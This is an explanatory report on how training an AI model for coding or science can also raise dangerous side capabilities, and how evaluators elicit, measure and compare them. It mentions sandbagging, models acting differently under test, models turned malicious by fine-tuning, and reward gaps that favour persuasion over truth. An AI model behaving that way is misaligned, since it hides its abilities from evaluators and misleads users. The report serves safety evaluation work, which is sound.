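# Finding harmful capabilities that an AI model gains while being trained for something else

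## What it means for a harmful capability to come with a wanted one

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic described a new language model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find flaws in widely used software and write working exploits, which are programs that use such flaws to attack or take over a machine. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the company had not explicitly trained the model to do this. They attributed the ability to "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

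Customers wanted those improvements. The ability that developers set out to improve is the target skill, and a side capability is a different ability that improves during the same training. Tests of the target skill do not measure side capabilities. A safety evaluator therefore has to ask which side capabilities could do serious harm, how much they improved, and whether the tests in use would have detected the improvement.

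Meta built one such model, Code World Model, to write and reason about code. A model that is good at code may also be good at automating attacks on computers, so Meta tested it for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology before releasing it for download. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares it with three other downloadable models, places it at about their level or below, and concludes that the release adds no new catastrophic risk. This comparison is a sensible check before a release, but it only addresses whether attackers gain anything they could not already download. Finding out whether training on code raised the model's hacking ability would require comparing the model with an earlier version of itself.

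### How a model gets its abilities

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the network in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote, this takes weeks or months of computing over billions or trillions of examples. The resulting base model has learned a good deal of chemistry, programming and rhetoric, though nobody chose those subjects one by one.

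Post-training then shapes the base model for use. Developers may fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples of some task. Or they may use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and the training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Sometimes people score the answers. For mathematics and code, a program can often score them by checking the result or running the code against tests, which developers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Nobody has to read the answers, so the model can train on a very large number of problems.

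Post-training also includes refusal training, in which developers train the model to turn down harmful requests. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers do this even with models that already have potentially dangerous knowledge.

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. The most direct way to see what a training stage changed is to compare a checkpoint from before it with one from after it. Developers also build a scaffold around the finished model, which is software that gives it a memory, tools such as a command line or a web browser, and repeated turns in which to use them. The same checkpoint may fail a task in a chat window but complete it inside a good scaffold.

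According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and extra computing at the time of use, and less from making models bigger. A rule that required new safety tests only when a developer trained a larger model would miss such gains.

Latent capabilities are abilities that a model has but does not show in ordinary use or standard tests. Elicitation means trying to bring them out through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for AI must do this. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), their methods must be at least state of the art and must match what potential misusers could manage themselves. The second requirement matters in practice because the best a model can do depends on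 the time, money and skill put into eliciting it.

### Capability and propensity

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give working definitions of capabilities and propensities, the two things an evaluator might measure. A model has a capability if it would usually succeed at a task when it tried, barring unfavourable background conditions. Its propensities are its behavioural tendencies. Their example is a model that knows how to instruct somebody in developing a bioweapon but refrains from doing so.

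"Tried" is an awkward word for a program, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) keeps it in quotation marks. The paper also distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it on some occasion. Tests measure performance. To infer competence, evaluators try to ensure that only a lack of ability could prevent success, but one can always doubt whether they have done so. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes one way they can fail. A system that communicates very well but has little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks, so someone who saw only its score would judge it a weak persuader.

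Training can also change what a model tends to do in ways nobody intended. Bengio and colleagues mention models that were fine-tuned on insecure code and then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Detecting such a change in propensity requires different tests from detecting a new capability.

Propensity and capability are most often confused when a model refuses. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured them separately in Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. They measured propensity by asking each model openly dangerous questions and counting how often it complied. For capability, they used multiple-choice questions innocuous enough that models rarely refuse them, and took whichever of the four letters the model rated most probable as its answer. This let them score a model even when it would have refused to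 answer.

With safeguards in place, the models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests. After the researchers removed the safeguards, compliance went as high as 95%. Accuracy on the biology questions barely changed, staying at about 55% for the smallest model and about 85% for the largest, so the refusals had not shown how much the models knew.

They then multiplied the two measures to get a rough figure for how much dangerous help a model would actually give. A model that is right 85% of the time and complies 5% of the time scores about 0.04. If it complied 95% of the time, it would score about 0.81. Among the models with safeguards intact, the score stayed roughly level from small to large, because refusals improved along with knowledge. An evaluator who tested only those versions would have missed the growth in knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that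 the figure is crude, since a model may do worse on truly dangerous questions than on the innocuous ones that stand in for them, and they studied only two families of models.

### What a low score can hide

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) holds that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. A dangerous model can do badly on a test for at least three reasons.

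A model may have an ability that a test fails to bring out. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran simulated attacks on computer networks in which a model could process up to 100 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Claude Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit, and the institute expected it to do better with more tokens. Meta gave the models in its hacking tests only two basic tools, and noted that a richer scaffold (the software and tools around a model) might have brought out abilities that its tests missed.

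The model may also have the ability but withhold it. Outright refusals are easy to spot in a transcript, but Meta found a less obvious kind in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which sometimes described in general terms how to solve a hacking challenge but never took the steps. Meta called these "soft refusals" and thought they might help explain why the model solved none of the hardest challenges in one test. The evidence is slight, because the other three models each solved only one in eight of those challenges. A model may also perform below its ability on purpose or because someone trained or told it to, which researchers call sandbagging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

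The remaining possibility is that the model lacks the ability but could gain it with little extra training. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) used a technique called unlearning to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from a small model. When they fine-tuned the model on text about the same subject, its score recovered. They acknowledge that their method, which altered only three layers of the network, may have obscured the knowledge more than erased it. Bengio and colleagues report that later researchers have reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 examples. Models can also gain abilities they never had from little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who produced highly capable models by fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger model.

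How much this matters depends on who can train the model. Anyone with the hardware can retrain a model whose weights are public. Meta nevertheless left malicious fine-tuning out of its assessment because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. It said it intended to explore such tests later.

In an invented example, four models each score 20% on a test of exploit writing. The evaluators then add help one step at a time, keeping each step in place when they add the next.

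| What lies behind the first score | Standard test | Better tools, more attempts | Refusals also removed | 500 training examples also added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present, poorly drawn out | 20% | 65% | 66% | 70% |
| Present, withheld | 20% | 23% | 67% | 70% |
| Absent, cheap to add | 20% | 22% | 23% | 64% |
| Absent, costly to add | 20% | 22% | 23% | 27% |

The standard test cannot distinguish the model in the bottom row from the other three, though people reassured by a low score usually have that model in mind. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a test recorded and the best score reachable with stated resources. For the model in the top row, the gap is 45 points with tools and attempts alone. For the model in the third row, it is 3 points if the resources exclude training and 44 if they include training on 500 examples, so a figure for the gap means little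 unless the resources are stated.

Real results will be less tidy than these. An evaluator who looked only at the last column would see three models with nearly the same high score, and could not tell which of them had the ability all along.

### WMDP and the use of proxies

Evaluators often cannot test a dangerous task directly, because a public test of weapon-making would help anyone who wanted to make a weapon. A proxy benchmark instead tests safer knowledge or tasks that are closely related to the dangerous ones. Dombrowski and colleagues took their innocuous questions from one such benchmark, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Meta also used. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

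Li and colleagues set out the stages an attacker would have to pass through in each field, then wrote questions about what the attacker would need to know. They did not want to publish the hazardous knowledge itself, because a collection of it would help attackers, so they asked about its precursors, neighbours and components. A precursor is earlier research on which the dangerous work would build, a neighbour is a topic near the boundary of what is too sensitive to publish, and a component is one part of a weapon that needs several. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Experts also flagged anything they thought sensitive, and in biology and chemistry two more experts checked every question for sensitive material.

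Knowledge near a hazard might not reflect knowledge of the hazard itself. The researchers could partly check this using 122 biology questions they had removed from the public set as too sensitive. They tested one small model on these questions before and after unlearning, and both times its accuracy was similar to its accuracy on the public questions. This gives some support for the proxy, but the test covered only one model and one of the three fields.

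Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker. They add that a high-scoring model is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon.

Meta's results support the point about high scores. The four models it tested answered between 61% and 71% of a selection of the cybersecurity questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. None of them fully broke into any of ten practice machines, even though Meta told them what kinds of flaw were present and supplied the answer to any step they failed. In a separate test of 40 hacking challenges, Llama 4 Maverick, which had the highest knowledge score, solved the fewest (7), while gpt-oss-120b, which had the lowest, solved the most (11). These numbers are small, but they give no reason to infer a model's hacking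 skill from its knowledge score.

The claim about low scores holds only if the model has answered as well as it can, without withholding what it knows. It also applies only to the model as it stands, since the fine-tuning experiment shows how knowledge can come back after a low score.

Multiple-choice questions take little effort to run, so they are a reasonable early step, and a high score is a reason to go on to harder tests. The whole assessment starts with deciding which harmful abilities to test for, including some that nobody has listed. The evaluator then tries to get the model to perform as well as a realistic misuser could make it perform, and checks whether the tests would have caught an ability the model was hiding. If a harmful ability has increased, comparing checkpoints can help find which training caused it. If the tests find no increase, the evaluator still has to judge how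 strong that evidence is and what to watch for after release.

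## Why training for one skill raises others

A language model uses one set of weights for everything it does. If training adjusts those weights to improve software repairs, the model also uses the adjusted weights to answer chemistry questions or plan an attack. Other abilities are therefore likely to change too, though we can't tell from this alone which ones will change or by how much. A harmful ability can rise along with a wanted one through four mechanisms: shared skills, shared knowledge, predictions of harm that someone can use to cause harm instead of preventing it, and rewards that only approximate what developers want.

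### Shared skills and shared knowledge

A model rewarded for repairing code gets a lot of practice at tracing what a user can type and what the program does with it, which is also how an attacker finds flaws. Suppose an online shop's order form accepts a quantity of minus three, which would make the shop pay the customer. A maintainer and a thief would both find this flaw by tracing the input through the code. They would differ only in the last step, when the maintainer adds a check and the thief places the order.

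*unix-ctf* (2026) describes an experiment on component skills like these. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model on tasks in Unix, a family of operating systems common on servers. Its success on unseen tasks of the same kind rose from 11.6% to 27.6%. They also tested it on 100 hacking puzzles from a 2019 competition. Training changed which kinds of puzzle the model solved more than it changed the total, and the gains seemed to be mainly in puzzles that required Unix skills. A larger gain in the target skill need not bring a larger gain in hacking. A second version, first trained on worked examples, reached 43.6% on the Unix tasks but solved only 23 of the puzzles, compared with 32 for the first version.

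Knowledge can also serve two purposes. A poisoner could learn what to mix from a safety sheet that warns laboratory staff never to mix two particular chemicals. A model that learns to answer chemistry questions accurately has to learn such facts, whoever asks for them later. It also learns the ordinary science that an untrained poisoner would lack.

### Predicting harm and rewarding approval

Some models have to predict harm in order to avoid it. Suppose a program searches for new medicines by scoring each candidate on its usefulness minus its predicted toxicity. Candidate A has a usefulness of 8 and a toxicity of 1, so it scores 7. Candidate B has a usefulness of 6 and a toxicity of 9, so it scores minus 3, and the program discards it. If someone changes the minus sign to a plus, A scores 9 and B scores 15, so the program ranks the more toxic candidate first. Researchers have reversed a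 real drug-design model in much this way. The reversal needs no new knowledge, and it works better the more accurately the model predicts toxicity. A filter that recognises manipulative messages has the same weakness, since someone could use its score to pick the most manipulative of a hundred drafts.

The fourth mechanism arises because developers can seldom reward exactly what they want. They want true and helpful answers, but they often reward answers that people like. Suppose a model can answer a medical question honestly, by saying that only a blood test could settle it, or it can make a confident guess. If raters without medical training prefer the guess six times in ten, training makes confident guesses more likely. The model then gets practice at convincing people whether or not it is right.

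Rewards for code have a similar gap, because code can pass its tests without working properly. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, rewarded a model for the share of requested changes it got right. A model could raise that share by breaking features that already worked, so they gave no reward if any test of the existing features failed, even when every requested change was correct. They could enforce this rule because a program can check the old features, whereas a rater who does not know the right answer has no comparable way to catch a persuasive wrong one.

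### Small gains over many steps

Many harmful tasks take a series of steps, and failing at one step can mean failing the whole task. If a task has ten steps and a model succeeds at each with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *p*¹⁰. That is about 11% at *p* = 0.80 and about 60% at *p* = 0.95, so cutting the failure rate at each step from 20% to 5% makes the model more than five times as likely to complete the task.

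| Success at each step | Ten steps | Thirty steps | Ten steps, one retry at each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.6% | under 0.1% | 17% |
| 70% | 3% | under 0.1% | 39% |
| 80% | 11% | 0.1% | 66% |
| 90% | 35% | 4% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 98% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 99.9% |

The last column assumes that the model notices each failure and can retry that step once, so its chance of completing a step becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)². For a model at 80%, one retry helps slightly more than raising *p* to 95%. Training a model to check its own work can therefore make it considerably better at attacks, even if every training example was harmless.

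Real tasks can be harder or easier than this arithmetic implies. A failed step in an attack may alert the defender and leave no chance to retry. Steps also differ in difficulty, and the success rate for the whole task can't exceed the rate for its hardest step. If nine steps succeed 95% of the time and the tenth only 10% of the time, the model succeeds in about 6% of attempts, and perfecting the nine easy steps would raise that only to 10%. To predict a jump in success at a dangerous task, an evaluator therefore needs to know which step is hardest and whether ordinary training is making the model better at it.

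### Why a steady rise can look like a leap

Suppose *p*, the chance of completing each step, rises by five percentage points with each new version of a model. As *p* goes from 60% to 75% over three versions, success on the ten-step task rises from 0.6% to about 6%. It rises from 11% to 60% over three later versions, as *p* goes from 80% to 95%. Someone who ran the task 20 times on each version would probably see no successes at first and about twelve a few versions later, even though the underlying skills had improved steadily.

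Researchers have argued about sudden jumps in ability since *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Performance stays near chance until models reach a certain size, then climbs well above chance. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the choice of metric might produce the jump. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains their argument, all-or-nothing metrics such as exact match show sharp jumps, while the probability a model gives to each correct token improves smoothly over the same range of model sizes.

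One test in Mehta and colleagues' coding experiment scored each task as all or nothing. Before training, the model failed 83 of 113 tasks, but the median failed attempt passed 86% of the checks on the requested feature. On one task, it passed 121 of 137 checks and failed the other 16 because it had put two functions in the wrong place. After training, it passed all 137, so its official score on that task rose from zero to one, though the first attempt had been nearly complete.

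The choice of metric does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports results for two multiple-choice tests at successive checkpoints, using continuous measures instead of accuracy, including the probability a model gave to the correct answer. Performance still began to improve only after the model's error at predicting text had fallen below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) complicates both positions by showing that random starting points matter. With the same data and settings, one series of models of increasing size can show a sudden rise while another shows a steady one. On this account, scale gradually changes the probability that a training run will learn the skill, so extrapolating from one series of small models could mislead an evaluator.

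An all-or-nothing measure is often the right one for dangerous tasks, because an attack that completes nine steps out of ten may do no harm. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument does not make a jump in completed attacks less real, but it is a reason for evaluators to record partial progress too, since scores for separate steps can rise while the rate of complete success is still close to zero.

### Hazardous knowledge and general ability

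If skills and knowledge spill over widely, models that are better in general should also have more hazardous knowledge. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this on chat models in *Safetywashing*. They collected 26 models' scores on 12 ordinary tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled the scores on each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then combined each model's 12 scores into one general capability score, using the weighted sum on which the models differed most, which statisticians call the first principal component.

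A single sum of test scores can hold most of their information when the scores rise and fall together. If every pair among *b* tests had the same correlation *r*, the first principal component would weight the tests equally and capture (1 + (*b* − 1)*r*)/*b* of the variance. For 12 unrelated tests, that share is 8%. Ren and colleagues' ordinary tests had an average correlation of 0.675, for which the formula gives 70%. They report 70.8%.

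They then compared the general score with scores on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge. The rank correlations were 87.5% for biology, 81.1% for chemistry and 86.0% for cybersecurity, where 100% would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both measures. The published figures are negative because Ren and colleagues scored WMDP as a safety test, so models with less of this hazardous knowledge scored higher. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that measure much the same thing.

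Later work has also found that one component dominates in newer models, but it has not repeated the comparison with WMDP. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) puts that component's share at 79.4% for recent leading models, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between tests from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 between tests within a category. A speaker in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* said that results in biology seemed to be matching trends in other fields.

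These correlations come from comparing finished models, which differ in size, data, age and developer. A large model may beat a small one at both programming and chemistry because it trained for longer on more text, even if learning to program taught it no chemistry. In Ren and colleagues' data, the amount of computing used in training predicted WMDP scores about as well as general capability did, with correlations of 91.1%, 83.0% and 85.7%. Epoch AI adds that a wide range of release dates inflates such figures, because models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

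Developers may also be training the abilities separately. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two explanations for the dominant component of benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Test scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes a smaller second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's Claude models stand out on it, doing well at tasks that involve acting on a computer and less well at vision and advanced mathematics.

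Some developers train hacking skills directly. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which a model must reproduce known security flaws in real software, drawn from a collection of tens of thousands of confirmed cases. If that model improved at both programming and hacking, an outsider who saw only the scores might think the hacking gain was a side effect of other training. Comparing checkpoints would not settle the question unless the evaluator knew what the model was trained on between them.

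### Where the abilities come apart

Models that know more general science also tend to know more about hazards, but their general knowledge overstates their hazard knowledge. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on 3,773 multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry. Of these, 304 concerned a specific hazard, and the rest covered the ordinary science behind it. The models ranked in nearly the same order on the 304 hazard questions as on the full test, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But 11 of the 12 were less accurate on the hazard questions, by as much as 7.3 points, and the average change across all 12 was a drop of 3.8 points. This gap is modest, and the hazard questions may just have been harder. Since 265 of them were about chemistry, the result is also weak evidence about biology.

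Specialised models show a larger separation. In Meta's tests, the two models built for programming, Code World Model and Qwen3-Coder, scored 64.6% and 65.9% on the chemistry part of WMDP. The two general models scored 73.3% and 76.5%. The margins of error are more than four points either way, but the pattern fits the idea that training on code adds little knowledge of chemistry. Newer models do not always score higher on chemistry either. Beam, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), scored 62.4% on the same questions, while the best model in that comparison scored 78.2%.

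Unlearning gives further evidence that hazardous knowledge can be separated from general ability. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that one unlearning method lowered WMDP scores while largely preserving general ability. Because unlearned knowledge can return, the scores may exaggerate how separable the two are. Filtering the training text is another way to separate them.

A low correlation between two tests doesn't establish that the skills they measure are independent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming test and a test of hard general knowledge, and concludes that the two skills are nearly independent. Small groups of models can produce almost any correlation, though. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety tests across seven models,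 but it vanished when they extended the comparison to 18.

Experiments that train a model and then test it on other tasks avoid comparing unlike models. Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a model already specialised in programming, on 1,000 tasks that involved changing existing software and 700 command-line tasks. They then ran six outside tests on it.

| Test | What it asks for | Before | After |
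| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixing issues in existing software | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | Adding new features | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Hard command-line tasks | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder and longer tasks | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | A revision of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | Building whole systems over hours | 5.0% | 25.0% |

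Some of these gains are measured on only a few tasks. The SWE-Marathon score rose from one task out of 20 to five, which could be chance, but the improvement across all the tests together is very unlikely to be chance. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which supplied the training tasks, so they had an interest in finding the tasks useful.

Mehta and colleagues also read transcripts of tasks that the model solved only after training. It had become better at meeting every stated requirement, testing its work against the request and leaving working features alone. They concluded that it had learned "a way of finishing work" and already had most of the subject knowledge. Such thorough checking would help with a long attack as much as with a long repair. It is unknown whether it did so here, because they give no separate score for the security tasks in the command-line tests.

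Other coding recipes transfer less. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) argues that narrow training makes a model better at one kind of test but not at coding in general. The tasks may explain the difference. Mehta and colleagues hid the tests for the requested changes from the model, so it had to work out whether its solution was right, a habit that is useful in almost any task. In earlier work, their group trained a model on office tasks that included no software engineering, and its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. An evaluator therefore cannot rule out a rise in hacking ability just because the training data had nothing to do with security.

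### Abilities that form before they show

A test given after a training stage may find an ability that formed earlier. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, showed this with small image generators. They trained a model on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then prompted it for a small blue circle, which was not in the training pictures. Early in training, the model drew something closer to one of the kinds it had been trained on. But the researchers could get it to produce small blue circles by directly altering its internal activity, well before it would do so on request.

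These were toy models with tiny pictures, and Park and colleagues hypothesize that the result extends to large models. Yue and colleagues, whose work Mehta and colleagues cite, made a related claim about language models in 2025. They claimed that much of the gain from reinforcement learning on reasoning problems comes from making a model more likely to give solutions it could already produce occasionally.

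Suppose a model solves a hacking task in 2% of attempts. A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 100 attempts have an 87% chance of at least one success. If later training on ordinary code raises the rate to 60%, anyone who ran each version once would probably conclude that this training had created the ability. Running the earlier version 100 times would probably show that the model could already do the task, and that the training had made it succeed more often.

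## Chemistry and biology: tools for medicine that also model harm

### A drug generator with its score reversed

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company that looks for drugs for rare and infectious diseases, had a program called MegaSyn that generated new molecules. Machine-learning models predicted how strongly each molecule would act on a chosen target in the body and how toxic it would be. MegaSyn rewarded predicted activity and penalised predicted toxicity.

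A Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical and biological weapons invited the company to tell a conference how such technology could be misused. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* recounts that chief executive Sean Ekins and senior scientist Fabio Urbina decided to make MegaSyn reward toxicity as well as activity. In less than six hours, it produced 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, which surprised the researchers because the training data did not include them. Many others were new, and the model predicted they would be more toxic than the known weapons.

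Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues published the experiment in 2022 as *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. They withheld details of the method, and the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more, according to Ekins's slides *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. The researchers never made or tested any of the molecules, and they decided against narrowing down the list by computer.

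Some accounts make the result sound stronger than it was. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) called the 40,000 molecules highly toxic, but the figure counts molecules that a model predicted to be toxic. A search that keeps only the highest scores will also collect molecules whose toxicity the model has overestimated. Besides reversing the score, the researchers steered the search towards a known kind of weapon. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug-design methods, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the search, but did not show that the molecules were toxic.

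Experts disagree about how much closer this would bring anyone to a weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. The researchers were more worried about the step after design, making the molecule. *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons* (Hendrix, 2022) reports their warning that hundreds of companies make molecules to order under little regulation.

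### In what sense the ability was silent

Ordinary tests of MegaSyn would not have revealed this ability, because drug-design tests count toxic molecules as failures. The company's researchers had not looked for it either. They had worked on neurotoxins, but wrote that "the thought had never previously struck us."

But the company had built its toxicity models on purpose and published some of them. Von Csefalvay (2022) replied in *A different shade of grey* that just about anyone who had worked in computational drug design knew that a program for lowering toxicity could be inverted to raise it. A reviewer could therefore have found the problem by reading a description of the software and asking what it would do with the opposite goal, but nobody responsible for the program had asked.

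Leaving the most toxic molecules out of the training data may not stop a model from predicting their toxicity. Campbell, Herington and White (2026), in *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, tested this kind of omission on a harmless property, how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, and found that models could still extrapolate to the omitted molecules. Adding random errors to the sensitive part of the data worked better, since it made the models' predictions less accurate there. Doing this with toxicity data would also hinder drug designers, who need accurate predictions to keep their own molecules safe.

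### Models of proteins and genomes

Biological AI models learn from data such as DNA sequences and protein structures instead of ordinary text. They can predict results that would otherwise require many laboratory experiments. As *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* points out, a model that predicts how well proteins bind can help design a treatment for a viral infection, but the same predictions could help someone make a virus more dangerous.

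Evo 2 is a large model of this kind. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, its developers trained it on more than 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA and RNA, from over 128,000 genomes. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) presents it as a tool for predicting the effects of genetic changes and designing new sequences. For safety, the developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals and plants, but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria.

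Anyone can download Evo 2 and train it further, so evaluators have to test the exclusion on altered versions as well as the released one. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes BioRiskEval, a set of tests that does this for models with public weights. The tests cover modelling viral sequences, predicting the effects of mutations and predicting virulence, which is how severe a disease a virus causes. The researchers used fine-tuning and probing, which means training a simple statistical model to read information from the larger model's internal activity. They concluded that harmful knowledge may persist despite the filtering, and that common techniques can recover it.

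A model that succeeds after fine-tuning may have learned the information during fine-tuning or already held it. If a probe succeeds with little training, the model probably already held it, which suggests that the exclusion failed.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tests filtering more directly, by removing all viral proteins from the training data. This made models substantially worse at three tasks involving viral proteins, and larger models lost more performance. Performance on other proteins largely held up. Further training on the missing virus families restored the lost performance with little compute, although the compute needed rose with model size and might become an obstacle for much larger models.

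These protein models needed data from a virus family to model it well, and did not readily generalise from other families. Campbell and colleagues' chemical models, by contrast, could extrapolate beyond their training data. Whether excluding data works therefore depends on whether a model can infer the missing part from what remains. If it can't, controlling access to the excluded data may give some protection even after the model is public.

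Another safeguard applies later, when companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer is asking for something dangerous. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used openly available design tools to propose new versions of hazardous proteins, working only on computers. The screening software did not reliably detect them. The researchers worked with the companies on patches, which greatly improved detection of the versions most likely to still function.

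These tools are designed to redesign proteins, which has many uses in medicine. Tests of design quality would have shown only that the tools were getting better. Researchers found the weakness by testing the tools together with a safeguard built before such tools were common.

### Laboratory knowledge in general language models

General language models learn biology from text, including practical knowledge of how to get experiments to work. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues introduced in 2025, covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting but excludes explicitly hazardous material. In the version used for recent models, each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it includes every true statement and no false one. This allows between 16 and 1,024 possible selections per question, so guessing would rarely succeed.

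The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives scores on this test and three related ones for 13 models with public weights. The company Reflection developed Beam for coding, reasoning and work as an agent.

| Test | Subject | Expert reference | Beam | Best of 13 models | Beam's rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with dangerous pathogens | 31% | 61% | 61% | 1st |
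| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | Virology methods and troubleshooting | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% | Tied 3rd |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% | 8th |
| World-Class Biology | Advanced research problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% | 8th |

The expert reference for virology is the score experts achieved, while the other three references are levels above the typical expert's score. On the pathogen and molecular biology tests, experts answered questions in their own fields, so the models' higher scores were not due to experts being tested on unfamiliar subjects.

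Beam's first place on the pathogen test means little by itself. Each model attempted 100 questions three times, and the difference between Beam's 61% and the next model's 60.7% is about one answer in 300. All 13 models beat the expert reference, and the lowest scored 48.3%. The contrast with Beam's middling rank on routine molecular biology is more useful to an evaluator, because someone who screened models by those general scores might not have looked further at Beam.

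Compared with other models, Beam did much worse in chemistry. It scored 62.4% on the chemistry part of WMDP, near the bottom of the group, where the lowest score was 58.6%. Reflection's account of the training gives no good reason to think that training on code improved Beam's knowledge of pathogens but not its chemistry.

Science and other technical subjects made up nearly 24% of the pretraining text, or 5.7 trillion of 23.8 trillion tokens, and 30% of the main stage that followed. During reinforcement learning, Beam trained on mathematics and science questions, of which 11% were about chemistry and 4% about biology. Reflection removed sexual content and some personal data from the pretraining text, but it describes no filter for hazardous biology or chemistry and says that filters for particular harms will come later. Beam therefore had ample opportunity to learn chemistry and biology directly.

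The scoring also differed. On the pathogen test, Beam ran at its highest effort setting and could reason at length before answering. On the chemistry test, the evaluators took the model's most probable answer letter, with no reasoning beforehand. Training that taught Beam to reason could therefore raise its pathogen score a good deal and its chemistry score hardly at all. The two results show that a model built for coding can also answer difficult questions about pathogens, but they do not show which training gave it that ability or whether it is much weaker in chemistry.

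In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, the second-highest rate of the 13 models, while answering 97.2% of harmless ones. This measures Beam's propensity to refuse, which offers limited reassurance because anyone can retrain the model.

### What novices achieve with a model's help

An uplift study compares what people can do with a model to what they can do without it or with a different one. Reflection recruited 20 people with no science background and gave ten of them an early version of Beam and the other ten Kimi K3, another model with public weights. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using only their assigned model. An expert scored each plan against 14 weighted criteria and considered how far it progressed through the necessary stages.

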